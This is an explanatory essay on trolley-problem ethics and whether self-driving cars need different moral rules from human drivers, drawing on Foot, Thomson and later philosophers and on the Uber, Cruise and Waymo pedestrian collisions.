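# Trolley-style dilemmas for autonomous machines, and whether machines need different rules from humans

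## The trolley problem and how it came to be asked of machines

The trolley problem is a puzzle in moral philosophy about when someone may kill one person to save several others. In its best-known form, a runaway trolley (a tram) is heading for five people, and somebody can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Philosophers have argued about the case and its variants since 1967. More recently, engineers, lawyers and psychologists have taken up a similar question about autonomous machines, which select and carry out actions without a person approving each one. Self-driving cars and some military drones are the usual examples. Both can face situations in which every option puts someone's life at risk. People disagree about whether the machine should then follow the moral rules that bind a human in its position (the same-rules view) or whether at least some rules for machines should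 differ from those for humans (the separate-rules view).

A trolley case is a choice in which some people will die unless the agent does something that kills fewer others. The sacrificial choice is the option that kills the few to save the many. Lillehammer explains in *The Trolley Problem* that philosophers usually use the term "trolley problem" to mean a comparison of two such cases that most people judge differently, even though the same deaths are at stake.

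### Foot's driver and judge

The British philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the runaway tram almost in passing in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). She imagined a driver who cannot stop and can only choose between two narrow tracks, one with five people working on it and the other with one. The tram will kill anyone on the track he chooses. She compared him with a judge facing a mob that holds five hostages and wants a culprit for some crime. Nobody knows who committed it, and the judge can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Foot thought it obvious that the driver should steer towards the one worker, but she wrote that most of us would be appalled if the judge framed the innocent man.

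Her target was the doctrine of double effect, a Catholic teaching that distinguishes intended harm from harm that is merely foreseen. People intend their ends and the means they choose to reach them, but they may foresee other results, even with certainty, without intending them. According to the doctrine, it is sometimes permissible to cause, as a side effect, a harm that it would be wrong to intend. This separates the driver from the judge. The driver does not need the workman to die. If the man found a foothold on the tunnel wall, the driver would not "leap off and brain him with a crowbar". The judge does need a death, and he would have to arrange another if the hanging failed.

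Foot had once found this convincing but gave it up. Suppose, she wrote, that a hospital could save five patients by manufacturing a certain gas, but that the process would send lethal fumes into the room of another patient who cannot be moved. His death would be a side effect of no use to anyone, yet the hospital must not make the gas. Her account relies mainly on the distinction between doing and allowing, that is, between killing someone and letting someone die. People have a negative duty not to injure others and a positive duty to help them, and the negative duty is in general stricter. The tram driver will injure somebody on either track, so he has only negative duties to weigh and should do the least injury he can. The judge would have to injure one man in order to help five, so the reasoning about the driver does not apply to him. Foot concluded that the size of the evil need not always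 decide the matter, but she did not rule out ever harming one person to help many.

### Thomson's bystander and footbridge

Foot's solution depends on the person at the controls being the driver. In *The Trolley Problem*, the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985) supposed instead that the driver has fainted and a bystander is standing next to a switch. The bystander kills one person if she throws it and lets five die if she does nothing. Thomson judged that she may throw it. If Thomson is right, killing one is not always worse than letting five die, and the distinction between doing and allowing cannot by itself explain why the bystander may throw the switch while a surgeon may not cut up a healthy visitor to his clinic to give the organs to five dying patients.

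Perhaps the surgeon acts wrongly because he uses the young man. This idea comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that one must never treat a person only as a means. Thomson proposed testing for this by asking whether the rescue would still work if the one person vanished just before it began. The surgeon could then save nobody, but the bystander could still save the five. However, she found a case which shows that the test is not a full explanation. In this case, the side track loops back to the main line, and the bystander needs the heavy man to be on it because only his body keeps the trolley from coming round and hitting the five. Thomson could not believe that an extra bit of track makes a major moral difference.

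The footbridge case, which Lillehammer traces to an article Thomson published in 1976, has a trolley but no switch. A very large man is leaning over the railing of a bridge above the track. If someone shoved him, he would fall in front of the trolley, and his weight would stop it before it reached the five. Everyone Thomson asked said the shove would be wrong. Her explanation has two parts. The bystander at the switch makes an existing threat fall on fewer people, and her means of doing so, turning a trolley onto a track, does not in itself infringe anyone's right. Using the gas in the hospital case does not meet the first condition, because it would create a new threat. Shoving the man does not meet the second, because toppling him off a footbridge wrongs him even if he lands unhurt.

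Rights of this kind can also come from a promise. In another of Thomson's variants, the mayor has put picnic tables on a disused siding and guaranteed the patients of a nearby hospital that no trolley will ever turn onto it. One of them is having lunch there when the mayor has the chance to switch a runaway trolley onto the siding. Thomson thought he clearly may not do so, and was surprised to meet people who disagreed.

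Professional philosophers split over these cases roughly as one would expect. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, asked English-speaking philosophers around the world what one ought to do in each. In the switch case, 63 per cent of 1,736 respondents accepted or leaned towards turning the trolley and 13 per cent towards leaving it. In the footbridge case, 22 per cent of 1,740 were for pushing and 56 per cent against.

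Thomson later joined the minority who oppose throwing the switch. *Thomson's Trolley Switch* (Shaver, 2011) reconstructs her 2008 argument, which adds a third option: the bystander can turn the trolley onto herself. Morality does not require her to do so. But if she would not sacrifice herself, she cannot decently sacrifice a stranger, and since few of us would sacrifice ourselves, few of us may throw the switch. Shaver replied that this point concerns character and does not settle whether the act is permissible. A president who once dodged the draft may be badly placed to order one, yet the order may still be right. Even in 2008, Thomson held that a driver, who will kill either one or five, must turn towards the one.

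### Why "kill the fewest" is not enough

Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome. Its best-known form, utilitarianism, measures outcomes by happiness or welfare. A straightforward consequentialist treats the switch and footbridge cases alike. One death is better than five, so it is right to turn the trolley and right to push the man. The surgeon should also operate, provided that nothing else important follows from it. Many consequentialists dislike that result. *Deontological Ethics* (2007), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes one way to avoid it, which is to judge rules by their consequences and acts only by whether they fit the rules. A rule against killing healthy patients might well have better effects than a rule that lets surgeons weigh the lives at stake each time. This version of consequentialism has some relevance to machines,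 because anyone who programs a machine sets a rule.

Deontology is the view that some acts are forbidden or required whatever their outcome. Deontologists can easily condemn the push and the transplant, and most of them permit the switch, but for different reasons. Some appeal to what the agent intends, others to what the agent causes, and others to whether the victim's body is the means of rescue. They disagree about the loop, because those who forbid all using of people must forbid turning the trolley there. All of them must also explain why, if killing is so wrong, one may not kill once to prevent five killings. Some critics of consequentialism don't accept that we must save the greater number even when nobody has to be killed. Elizabeth Anscombe, in a short reply to Foot, argued that a doctor who gives a scarce drug to one patient instead of five wrongs none of the five, because the drug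 was not owed to any of them.

"Kill the fewest" fits most people's judgment of the switch case because the two tracks differ in little except the number of people on them. In the footbridge case the numbers are the same, but the man is not on a track, nothing threatens him, and saving the five means putting him in the trolley's way. A rule based only on the number of deaths leaves out those facts. It may not fully explain the switch case either. Frances Kamm's example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, puts five people on each track. If only numbers mattered, the bystander could either turn the trolley or leave it. Kamm thinks it clear that she must leave it, which suggests that killing still needs a stronger justification than letting die, and that saving a net four lives provides that justification in the original case.

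### How a machine runs out of safe options

A self-driving car repeatedly estimates where the things around it are and where they will go, selects a trajectory (a path with speeds that it could follow over the next few seconds), and steers and brakes accordingly, without a passenger approving the choice. Good software can keep the car out of most dangerous situations, but the car still needs distance to stop. Braking distance is v²/2a, where v is the speed and a the deceleration, so doubling the speed quadruples the distance. At 7 metres per second squared, a reasonable figure for a dry road, a car needs about 14 metres to stop from 50 kilometres an hour and about 55 metres from 100. If a child runs out 10 metres in front of the slower car, it will still hit the child at about 26 kilometres an hour, even with the brakes fully on from the first instant. A computer can stop the car in a shorter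 distance than a person could because it reacts faster, but if the gap is still too short, the only other option is to swerve, and there may be a cyclist or a wall on either side.

Armed drones face the same dilemma for a different reason. Their purpose is to do harm, and while a missile is in flight, people can walk into or out of the area it will hit. Holding fire can also lead to deaths if the target is about to attack someone.

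In a trolley case, everyone knows who will die on each track. Foot remarked that in real life it would hardly ever be certain that the man on the track would be killed, but she set this uncertainty aside to isolate the principle. A car's software can only estimate what will happen, because a pedestrian may jump back or a cyclist may survive the impact. It therefore compares risks, calculated by multiplying the probability of a harm by its severity. A one-in-ten chance of killing two people comes to 0.2 expected deaths, while an even chance of killing one comes to 0.5, although the first option could kill more people. Whether this calculation captures what matters is disputed. Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless, in a chapter that Lillehammer summarises, argue that exposing someone to risk is already a kind of harm, and that innocent people have a right against it, though not an absolute one.

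### From philosophy seminars to engineering

Researchers were discussing "machine ethics" by 1987, long before anyone had to program a car for public roads. The trolley problem reached more of them in 2009, when the ethicist Wendell Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen published *Moral Machines*, a book on how to build machines that take moral considerations into account. The book opens with the runaway trolley and goes on to driverless trains, where a control system rather than a person might have to choose the track at a junction.

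Cars soon displaced trains as the standard example. The philosopher Patrick Lin, who wrote about them for the general press from 2013, pointed out that a driver in an emergency reacts in a moment, while programmers have months to think. In 2014 he asked whether a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists should hit the one wearing a helmet, who is more likely to survive, even though this would in effect penalise the rider for being careful. The same year Jason Millar, who works on the ethics of engineering, published the tunnel case, in which a child trips at the mouth of a narrow tunnel and the car must either hit the child or swerve into the rock and kill its passenger. Millar asked how the car should react and whether the passenger or the manufacturer should decide. The question of who decides hardly arises for Foot's driver, who is alone at the controls.

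Some people who write about self-driving cars do not think the trolley problem is a close comparison. Sven Nyholm still defends the comparison in another chapter of Lillehammer's collection. He argues, in part, that working out how cars differ from trolleys helps to show what matters about the cars.

### Three things a rule can govern

Much of the later disagreement is hard to follow without distinguishing the human's act, the machine's act and the designer's choice. One example can illustrate all three. A tram whose brakes have failed is approaching a junction, with five people on the line ahead and one on the branch.

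A human driver who sees five people on the track has perhaps two seconds to turn the tram or stay on course. Foot and Thomson were looking only for rules about how she should act.

In the next version, the cab is empty, and a control computer estimates from camera images that there are five people on one line and one on the other. The question is whether it should send the signal that moves the tram onto the branch. Some of the old vocabulary still applies, since one can count the dead and ask whether the act redirected an existing threat. But it is not obvious that a computer intends anything, and Thomson's later argument, about what the person at the switch would be willing to suffer herself, does not clearly apply to a device with no life to lose.

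The last case is set two years earlier, before any tram has run away, in the office where a team is writing the software. The team has to decide what every tram in the fleet will do at every junction, including how sure the system must be that it has counted people correctly, and whether it should have the power to change tracks in an emergency. This is the designer's choice, and the team makes it *ex ante*, before anyone knows who will be in which position. The person on the branch might turn out to be a stranger, a passenger's daughter or one of the programmers. An answer about the driver does not automatically apply to the designer's choice. Someone could think that the driver may turn the tram and still oppose giving the fleet that power, for instance because the cameras sometimes mistake signposts for people.

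## What self-driving cars have met on the road

Three collisions between self-driving cars and pedestrians, in 2018, 2023 and 2026, left enough data to show what the software did in the last seconds. None of the cars chose one person's life over another's, but each outcome depended partly on decisions the designers had made long before.

### Tempe, Arizona, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a Volvo running the company's experimental driving software, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The car was doing about 45 miles an hour (72 km/h), the speed limit, when its radar first detected the woman.

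| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and unknown object by turns | standing still or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
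| 1.5 | unknown object | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's past positions, so it never detected that the object was crossing the road. It also never labelled her a pedestrian. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although its fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times and its operators had occasionally encountered them.

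The software planned to steer round the woman 1.5 seconds before impact. By 1.2 seconds before impact that was no longer possible, and the situation became an emergency, which Uber defined mainly as one that needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared. In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. If the hardest permitted braking could still prevent a crash after that second, the car would brake that hard. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow down gently, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour, and braked only after the impact.

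Based on the recorded speeds, the car was roughly 22 metres away when the emergency began. Braking at 7 metres per second squared from that instant would have cut the impact speed to about 18 miles an hour. Uber's software could not have braked that hard immediately, even without the pause, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up.

Uber told investigators that it introduced the pause because it worried about false alarms, which would make the car manoeuvre violently for no reason. Sudden stops are also dangerous. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The pause plausibly made driving safer for people in the car and behind it, but more dangerous for anyone who really was in front. Uber relied on the operator to avoid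 hitting them.

The software did not compare the woman's life with anyone else's, and saving her would not have required anyone else to die. After the crash, Uber removed the pause and changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changed and to allow hard braking to soften an impact. Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through the newer software and reported that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the collision.

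### San Francisco, October 2023

The second car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and had nobody inside. Cruise commissioned a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, and an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to investigate. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined their timelines and judged the car more harshly than they had.

The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After it turned green, a woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection against the pedestrian signal. The Cruise car's software predicted that she would be out of its lane in time, and the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles an hour while she crossed in front of it. Oncoming traffic then stopped her in the Nissan's lane. The software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but it did not account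 for that possibility. The Nissan hit her at almost 22 miles an hour and threw her into the Cruise car's lane.

She entered that lane 0.78 seconds before the second impact, about 6.5 metres in front of the car. Exponent calculated that braking at that moment would have avoided hitting her. The car sent its braking command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 miles an hour. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent concluded that the car could not have predicted the accident. Koopman did not accept this as an excuse, because a pedestrian stranded in traffic a few feet away and another car hitting her were both warning signs, and at least some human drivers would have braked or swerved.

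The car stopped with the woman underneath it. A twentieth of a second later it set off again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to 7.7 miles an hour. Cruise explained that the software had classified the collision as a side impact, for which it was programmed to pull over rather than make an emergency stop. A map error also contributed, because the software did not detect that the car was already in the outermost lane. The car stopped when it detected that its wheels were slipping, but it still had not identified a person under it. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have known that something had happened and would not have driven on without looking.

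Pulling over after a minor collision usually makes sense, since a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. San Francisco had also complained about Cruise cars blocking its streets, and Koopman suggests that this criticism may have influenced the design. Here too, the car was following a rule that protected other traffic, not sacrificing the woman to save someone else. The rule was wrong for this situation because the woman needed the car to stay where it was and other traffic needed little protection.

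### Santa Monica, January 2026

On 23 January 2026, a car run by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), states that the car was empty after dropping off a passenger at the school, and that the child was crossing in the middle of the block. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the child came out from behind a tall SUV, and that the car detected them immediately and braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before hitting them. The child walked to the pavement with minor injuries.

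Waymo also used a model of a human driver to calculate that a fully attentive person in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 miles an hour, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. A car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 miles an hour as at 6, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed. *Waymo invente un “conducteur humain virtuel” pour tester ses voitures autonomes* (Servan, 2026) reports that Waymo has since developed another such model, ReD, which simulates a cautious human driver.

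This comparison is informative about reactions, but it puts the human driver in the car's place just as the child appears, presumably at the car's speed. A careful person might have been driving more slowly. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), opened an inquiry and noted that it was drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The most important decision was how fast to drive past parked cars outside a school, because a small difference in speed could have been enough to prevent the collision. A car that can slow from 17 to 6 miles an hour in a given distance can stop completely in the same distance from about 16, since √(17² − 6²) is 15.9. On Waymo's rounded figures, the car would have stopped in time if it had been going one or two miles an hour slower.

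### What the fleet's record can show

Such crashes are rare compared with the distance these cars drive. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo counted 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. The US insurers' road safety institute, an outside body, put the reduction in crashes at 68 per cent, according to San Vicente (2026), in *3,1 fois moins d'accidents*.

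These figures are good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people, but weaker evidence about deaths. *Driverless Cars and Human Error* (Defant, 2026) gives the US rate for 2024 as 1.19 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. At that rate, there would be about three deaths in 270 million miles, so a difference of one could easily be chance. The national rate also includes rural roads and motorways, so it is a poor comparison for a fleet that drives mainly in cities.

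These figures show almost nothing about dilemmas. Nobody knows how often a car has to choose between people. If it happened once in 100 million miles, Waymo's fleet would have met two or three cases, and the total would look much the same whichever way the cars had turned. A single percentage also doesn't show who benefits. Suppose that human drivers on certain routes would injure 60 people in vehicles and 40 on foot. A fleet that injured 18 people would have cut injuries by 82 per cent, whether 14 of the injured were in vehicles and 4 on foot, or 2 were in vehicles and 16 on foot. Both fleets would make both groups safer, but the second would give people in vehicles a larger share of the improvement. Telling the two apart would require separate counts for each group.

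The figures do raise a trolley-like question, though it is about government policy rather than what a car should do in an emergency. Replacing human drivers with safer machines would save many people, but it would also kill some who would have survived with human drivers. In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, Slotkin (2026) argues that delaying the switch is the greater wrong, and blames the delay partly on people's illusion that they drive better than average. Streetsblog USA's *The False ‘Trolley Problem’ At the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) rejects the choice as too narrow, arguing that we should plan for a world in which no car kills anyone, whoever or whatever is driving.

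### Engineers who say the choice never arises

Many engineers think that trolley-style dilemmas do not happen on the road. Andrew Chatham, who worked on Google's self-driving car project, said in 2016 that its cars had never had to choose between a pushchair and a grandmother. If one did, he added, "usually that would mean you made a mistake a couple of seconds earlier". Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed* (2016) was sympathetic to his view but said that some car would probably meet such a case eventually.

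In August 2026, David Twohig, an engineer who has worked for Waymo, went further and called the trolley problem for cars a myth in Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir*. He said that, in theory, a self-driving car could never get into a situation where it cannot prevent the accident. The magazine expressed doubt about this in its own summary, adding "Really?" after the claim.

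All three crashes give Chatham some support. In Tempe and San Francisco, earlier braking would have prevented the car from hitting anyone, and in Santa Monica a slightly lower speed might have. But Twohig's claim is much stronger and hard to defend in practice. A car that must be able to stop for anyone who might step out two metres ahead could not exceed about 19 km/h, even if it braked with no delay. Few people would ride in cars that slowed to that speed past every parked van. Good driving also cannot stop a lorry from crossing the centre line. A company that allows higher speeds because passengers want shorter journeys accepts that some collisions will be unavoidable.

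The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich raised another objection in *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018). He pointed out that trolley cases assume a car has too little control to avoid a collision but enough to select its victim, and that these assumptions are in tension. This is a serious difficulty at city speeds. Moving two metres sideways at 5 metres per second squared takes about 0.9 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels some 12 metres. It could stop in 14 metres, so there is hardly any distance at which it can swerve but not stop. At 100 km/h, however, the swerve takes about 25 metres and the stop about 55. If an obstacle appears 40 metres ahead, the car can steer round it but cannot stop in time, and somebody may be standing where it would go.

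The World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018) argues that a trolley-like collision requires a vanishingly unlikely combination of circumstances, so it is unsurprising that we never see one in the news or in court. This absence is fair evidence that such collisions are uncommon. However, a police report on a human driver who swerved seldom records what else the driver could have hit, and the driver may not know. A self-driving car's logs could show which trajectories its software considered, so better records might reveal more of these cases.

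### Whether trolley cases are the wrong model

Even if cars do sometimes face such choices, trolley cases may be a bad guide to them. Sven Nyholm defends the comparison in Lillehammer's collection, but he earlier co-wrote one of the best-known arguments for treating it with caution, *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (Nyholm and Smids 2016). In that paper, Nyholm and Smids imagine a heavy truck leaving its lane and coming straight at a car with five passengers. The car can escape only by swerving onto the pavement, where it will hit an elderly pedestrian.

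This resembles Foot's tram case in setting one life against five, but the car's software cannot know how much the truck weighs, whether its driver will steer back at the last moment or whether the passengers are wearing seat belts. Many people would refuse to hit the one person if he were certain to die. Nyholm and Smids suspected that many of them would accept a 1 per cent chance of killing him to save the five, and asked whether they would accept 10 per cent, a question that doesn't arise in standard trolley cases.

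They saw two further differences. The bystander at the switch is alone, has seconds to act, and knows almost nothing except how many people are at risk. Manufacturers, engineers, lawyers and ordinary citizens can all take part in deciding how a car's software should behave, and they have plenty of time to consider anything they think relevant. Philosophers also usually leave out who would be to blame, which is one of the first things people want to know after a real crash. In Tempe, the NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's safety culture, the pedestrian's own behaviour and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors.

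Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, replied that a thought experiment can include all of this. The switch might have only an 80 per cent chance of working, and the story could specify who would have to pay damages. This is a good answer on risk and responsibility, but it is less convincing on the number of people deciding, because a rule that many parties can accept may differ from the one any of them would choose alone.

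Himmelreich thought that ordinary driving raises more important moral questions than trolley cases do. A car has to approach a crosswalk when its view is partly blocked, or turn across oncoming traffic, and its designers must balance safety against other things, such as getting people where they want to go. These seemingly trivial situations happen constantly, and every car with the same software handles them the same way. He also argued that trolley cases seem to need a moral answer but actually need a political one, since people who disagree about morality still have to share the roads.

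Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, expected self-driving cars to use a method called a partially observable Markov decision process. The software cannot observe the true state of the road, so it assigns a probability to each possible state and updates these probabilities with new sensor readings after each action. Engineers assign a reward to each result, and the software looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward, counting later rewards for less. There is no single moment of decision like the one at the trolley switch. To teach such a system what to do in trolley cases, engineers would have to run it through hundreds or thousands of them and tell it each time which answer was right, but philosophers have not agreed on that answer. Roff concluded that we should examine the goals and rewards that engineers choose and stop arguing about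 trolleys.

Her description of the technology is persuasive, but conflicts between people remain in the choice of rewards. Suppose a needless emergency stop does an amount of harm c, mostly by endangering people inside and behind the car, and hitting a person does an amount of harm H. If the probability that the object ahead is a person is p, the expected harm of not braking is pH, so the car should brake whenever p is greater than c/H. If H is a thousand times c, it should brake whenever the probability is above 0.1 per cent. Somebody has to pick these numbers, and so decide how much danger to one group is acceptable to protect another.

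Basl and Behrends had a different objection, which they thought better than the ones they had answered. Much of a car's software learns from examples, and its designers must decide how many of those examples should be emergencies. They imagined two programmers who both want to save as many lives as possible. One wants to train the car for unavoidable crashes. The other fears that this would make it worse at ordinary driving, where most of the danger is. Suppose the training would save 40 lives a year in dilemmas but cause 50 more deaths on ordinary journeys. The principle "save the most lives" would then require both programmers to leave the training out, even if the resulting car sometimes broke that principle by hitting five people instead of one.

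The argument is valid if there is such a trade-off, which Basl and Behrends suppose for the sake of the example, but there may not always be one. Uber's engineers wrote the one-second pause as a rule, and they could remove it without retraining the car to drive. A company could likewise add a separate rule for emergencies and test whether it made normal driving worse.

Geoff Keeling defended trolley cases in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2020). He argued that they are deliberately simple, like controlled experiments. Keeping everything else fixed can show whether one feature, such as the number of people at risk, gives a reason to act one way or the other. That reason can still count in a real situation with many other features. Patrick Lin, whom Roff quotes, similarly argued that these cases help clarify whether numbers matter and whether killing is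 worse than letting die.

Keeling's position is closer to Basl and Behrends's than it may appear, since all three would use a trolley case to test a principle without needing the car to copy the verdict. The cases leave open how to weigh the reasons once risks replace certain deaths. Someone may be sure that killing is worse than letting die and still not know whether a car may impose a 1 per cent risk of death on a cyclist to spare its passenger a 3 per cent risk.

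### Rare choices and small transfers of risk

Explicit choices between people are therefore possible but probably very rare, and would arise mostly on faster roads. One incident on Uber's list from before the Tempe crash came fairly close. A vehicle was approaching rapidly in the test car's lane, and the operator took over, swerved and hit a parked car. If a person had been there instead of the parked car, the incident would have been much like the case of the truck and the pedestrian.

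Designers cannot avoid having some policy for such moments. Even a car that always brakes in its lane follows one, because it leaves the harm with whoever is in front. Stanford HAI's *Designing ethical self driving cars* proposes that the car should do all it physically can to avoid whoever has caused the danger, "without dragging anybody else into it". Under this rule, the car must not swerve into the elderly pedestrian, even to save five passengers. The article presents the rule as a solution to the trolley problem for cars. It may be a good one, but it is also a moral position that a consequentialist would reject.

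Small transfers of risk from one person to another are far more common. About four and a half seconds before the crash in San Francisco, the Cruise car moved slightly to the right within its lane, possibly because the woman was standing in the next one. That gave her more room and would have given less to anyone at the kerb. A car's software makes a similar adjustment every time it overtakes a cyclist, and some planning algorithms now explicitly divide the risk among the people nearby. The amounts are tiny, but they add up across a fleet. If passing a little closer added a one in 100 million chance of killing the cyclist each time, a fleet that overtook cyclists a billion times would kill about ten more of them, even if none of its cars ever faced a dilemma.

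## The same swerve made by a driver and by a programmed car

Jason Millar set out the tunnel case in a short Robohub article, *An ethical dilemma* (2014). The car can carry on and kill a child who has tripped in front of it, or swerve into the wall and kill its only occupant. In a variant closer to Foot's tram, five people are on the road ahead, one is standing at the side, and whoever is in the car will be unhurt. Staying on course kills the five, and swerving, the sacrificial choice, kills the one.

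Each case can have a human driver or a programmed car. In the human version, a woman at the wheel has about a second to turn it or hold it still. In the programmed version, she is reading in the back seat while the car's software detects the people and follows instructions that engineers chose two years earlier. The speeds, the brakes and the deaths are the same, so if the right answer differs, something about the change of driver must explain why. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, asks how one could justify saying that an automated car should not swerve while accepting that someone should divert a trolley in what looks like the same situation.

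Four differences between the driver and the programmed car might matter. The driver has no time to think. She acts once, while the program governs every car in the fleet. In the tunnel her own life is at stake, and software has no life to lose. Finally, she is steering at the moment of the crash, while the engineers finished their work long before it.

### A second to react and two years to plan

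Probably the most familiar argument for separate rules is Patrick Lin's point that a driver reacts in a moment while programmers have months to think. Handing control back to the passenger would not help. Ryan (2015), in *Kant is my co-driver*, notes that many people want to be able to override the computer when an accident is imminent, but replies that this is when humans do worst.

On this argument, we accept almost anything from a terrified driver, but not from people who had two years to consider what a car should do. That is true, but it mainly concerns blame. Philosophers distinguish a justification, which shows that an act was permissible, from an excuse, which concedes that the act was wrong but explains why the person deserves little or no blame. Panic is an excuse. If the driver hits five people when she should have hit one, her lawyer can say that nobody could have thought clearly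 in that second, but she needs that excuse only because hitting the five was wrong.

Lin's chapter *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* describes a robotic car that has stopped at a junction to let some children cross. A pickup truck is about to hit it from behind, which would damage the car and might give the passenger whiplash but would not kill anyone inside. The car is programmed to dash out of the way whenever it safely can, so it turns right, leaving nothing between the truck and the children. We would sympathize with a human driver who glanced in the mirror and did the same by reflex, but not with the car's engineers, who had time to ask who might be in front of it. Still, the better act is the same for the driver and the car. Anyone who knew about the children and had time to think should have stayed put and accepted the risk of whiplash.

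Defenders of separate rules can reply that panic sometimes removes a duty, rather than just excusing a failure to meet it. No driver may be able to compare, in half a second, what will happen to six people, and nobody has a duty to do the impossible. A computer may be able to do it. We can therefore ask different things of each, but the difference resembles that between a doctor and a passer-by at the scene of an accident. The doctor has to do more because she can do more, but both follow the same principle of giving what help they can. The gap between car and driver may also be small in practice. In *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, Davnall (2019) argues that this kind of dilemma is misplaced, given the limits on what a car can know and the way vehicles handle. On this argument, if a normally working car cannot stop in time, it is always safest to brake hard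 without swerving, which is also what a driving instructor might tell a learner.

Having time to plan gives engineers some duties that a driver doesn't have. Nyholm and Smids argue that a company that leaves its cars unprepared for such crashes knowingly gives up a responsibility to control what happens in traffic. A driver who has never thought about such crashes has done nothing wrong, but the engineers have to think about them and perhaps consult other people. These duties don't determine which way the car should go.

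### One rule for every car

The engineers choose one rule for the whole fleet before anyone knows who will be where. They can therefore argue for swerving without requiring anyone to put the greater good above their own survival.

Suppose six people face the variant with five ahead and one at the side, and each is equally likely to be in any of the six places. If cars stay on course, the five ahead die, so each person's risk of death is 5/6. If cars swerve, only the one at the side dies, so the risk is 1/6. All six would therefore choose the swerving rule from self-interest alone. Ryan makes the same point without the numbers, arguing that even from a selfish point of view, people will on average live longer if the machinery saves the most lives.

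The argument appeals especially to contractualists, who hold that a rule is acceptable if nobody could reasonably reject it. Many of them dislike adding up harms to different people, because a large enough number of small benefits could then outweigh one person's death. In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, the legal scholar Barbara Fried (2015) argues that many of their alternatives also add up harms, but under another name. The rest, she thinks, work only for "a handful of oddball cases at the margins of social life", not for the ordinary conduct that causes nearly all unintended harm. The instructions for a fleet of cars govern ordinary conduct on a very large scale, even if the five-and-one crash is unusual. If Fried is right, the programmers can hardly avoid counting expected deaths.

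However, the unanimous agreement depends on the equal chances. In Nyholm and Smids's case of the truck in the wrong lane, the five are inside the car and the one is on the pavement, and some people ride in cars far more than they walk. Let p be the probability that a person involved in such a crash is in the car. Their risk of death is p if cars stay on course and 1 − p if cars swerve, so the swerving rule lowers their risk only if p is more than one half. The figures in this table are invented, except for those in the first row.

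| Person | Chance of being in the car | Risk of death if cars stay | Risk of death if cars swerve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to be any of the six | 83% | 83% | 17% |
| Commutes by car | 95% | 95% | 5% |
| Mostly walks | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Never rides in a car | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Moderate inequality in people's chances of being in the car does not undermine the argument, since someone with a 60 per cent chance still gains from the swerving rule. People who mostly walk lose from it. In 100 such crashes, staying on course would kill 500 passengers, and swerving would kill 100 pedestrians. The swerving rule would save a net 400 lives, but pedestrians who never ride would have no selfish reason to accept it.

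Pedestrians might still welcome self-driving cars. Suppose that human drivers kill 30 in every million pedestrians a year, that self-driving cars would kill 10, and that the swerving rule would add one more. Eleven deaths are far fewer than 30, but a pedestrian can reasonably ask for the cars without the rule, and so for 10. In *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020), the philosopher Brian Berkey argues that programming choices should follow a principle of fairness in distributing risk as well as the accepted aim of reducing deaths and injuries. An ex ante argument that assumes equal chances cannot show why such a principle is needed, because nobody has a complaint when chances are equal.

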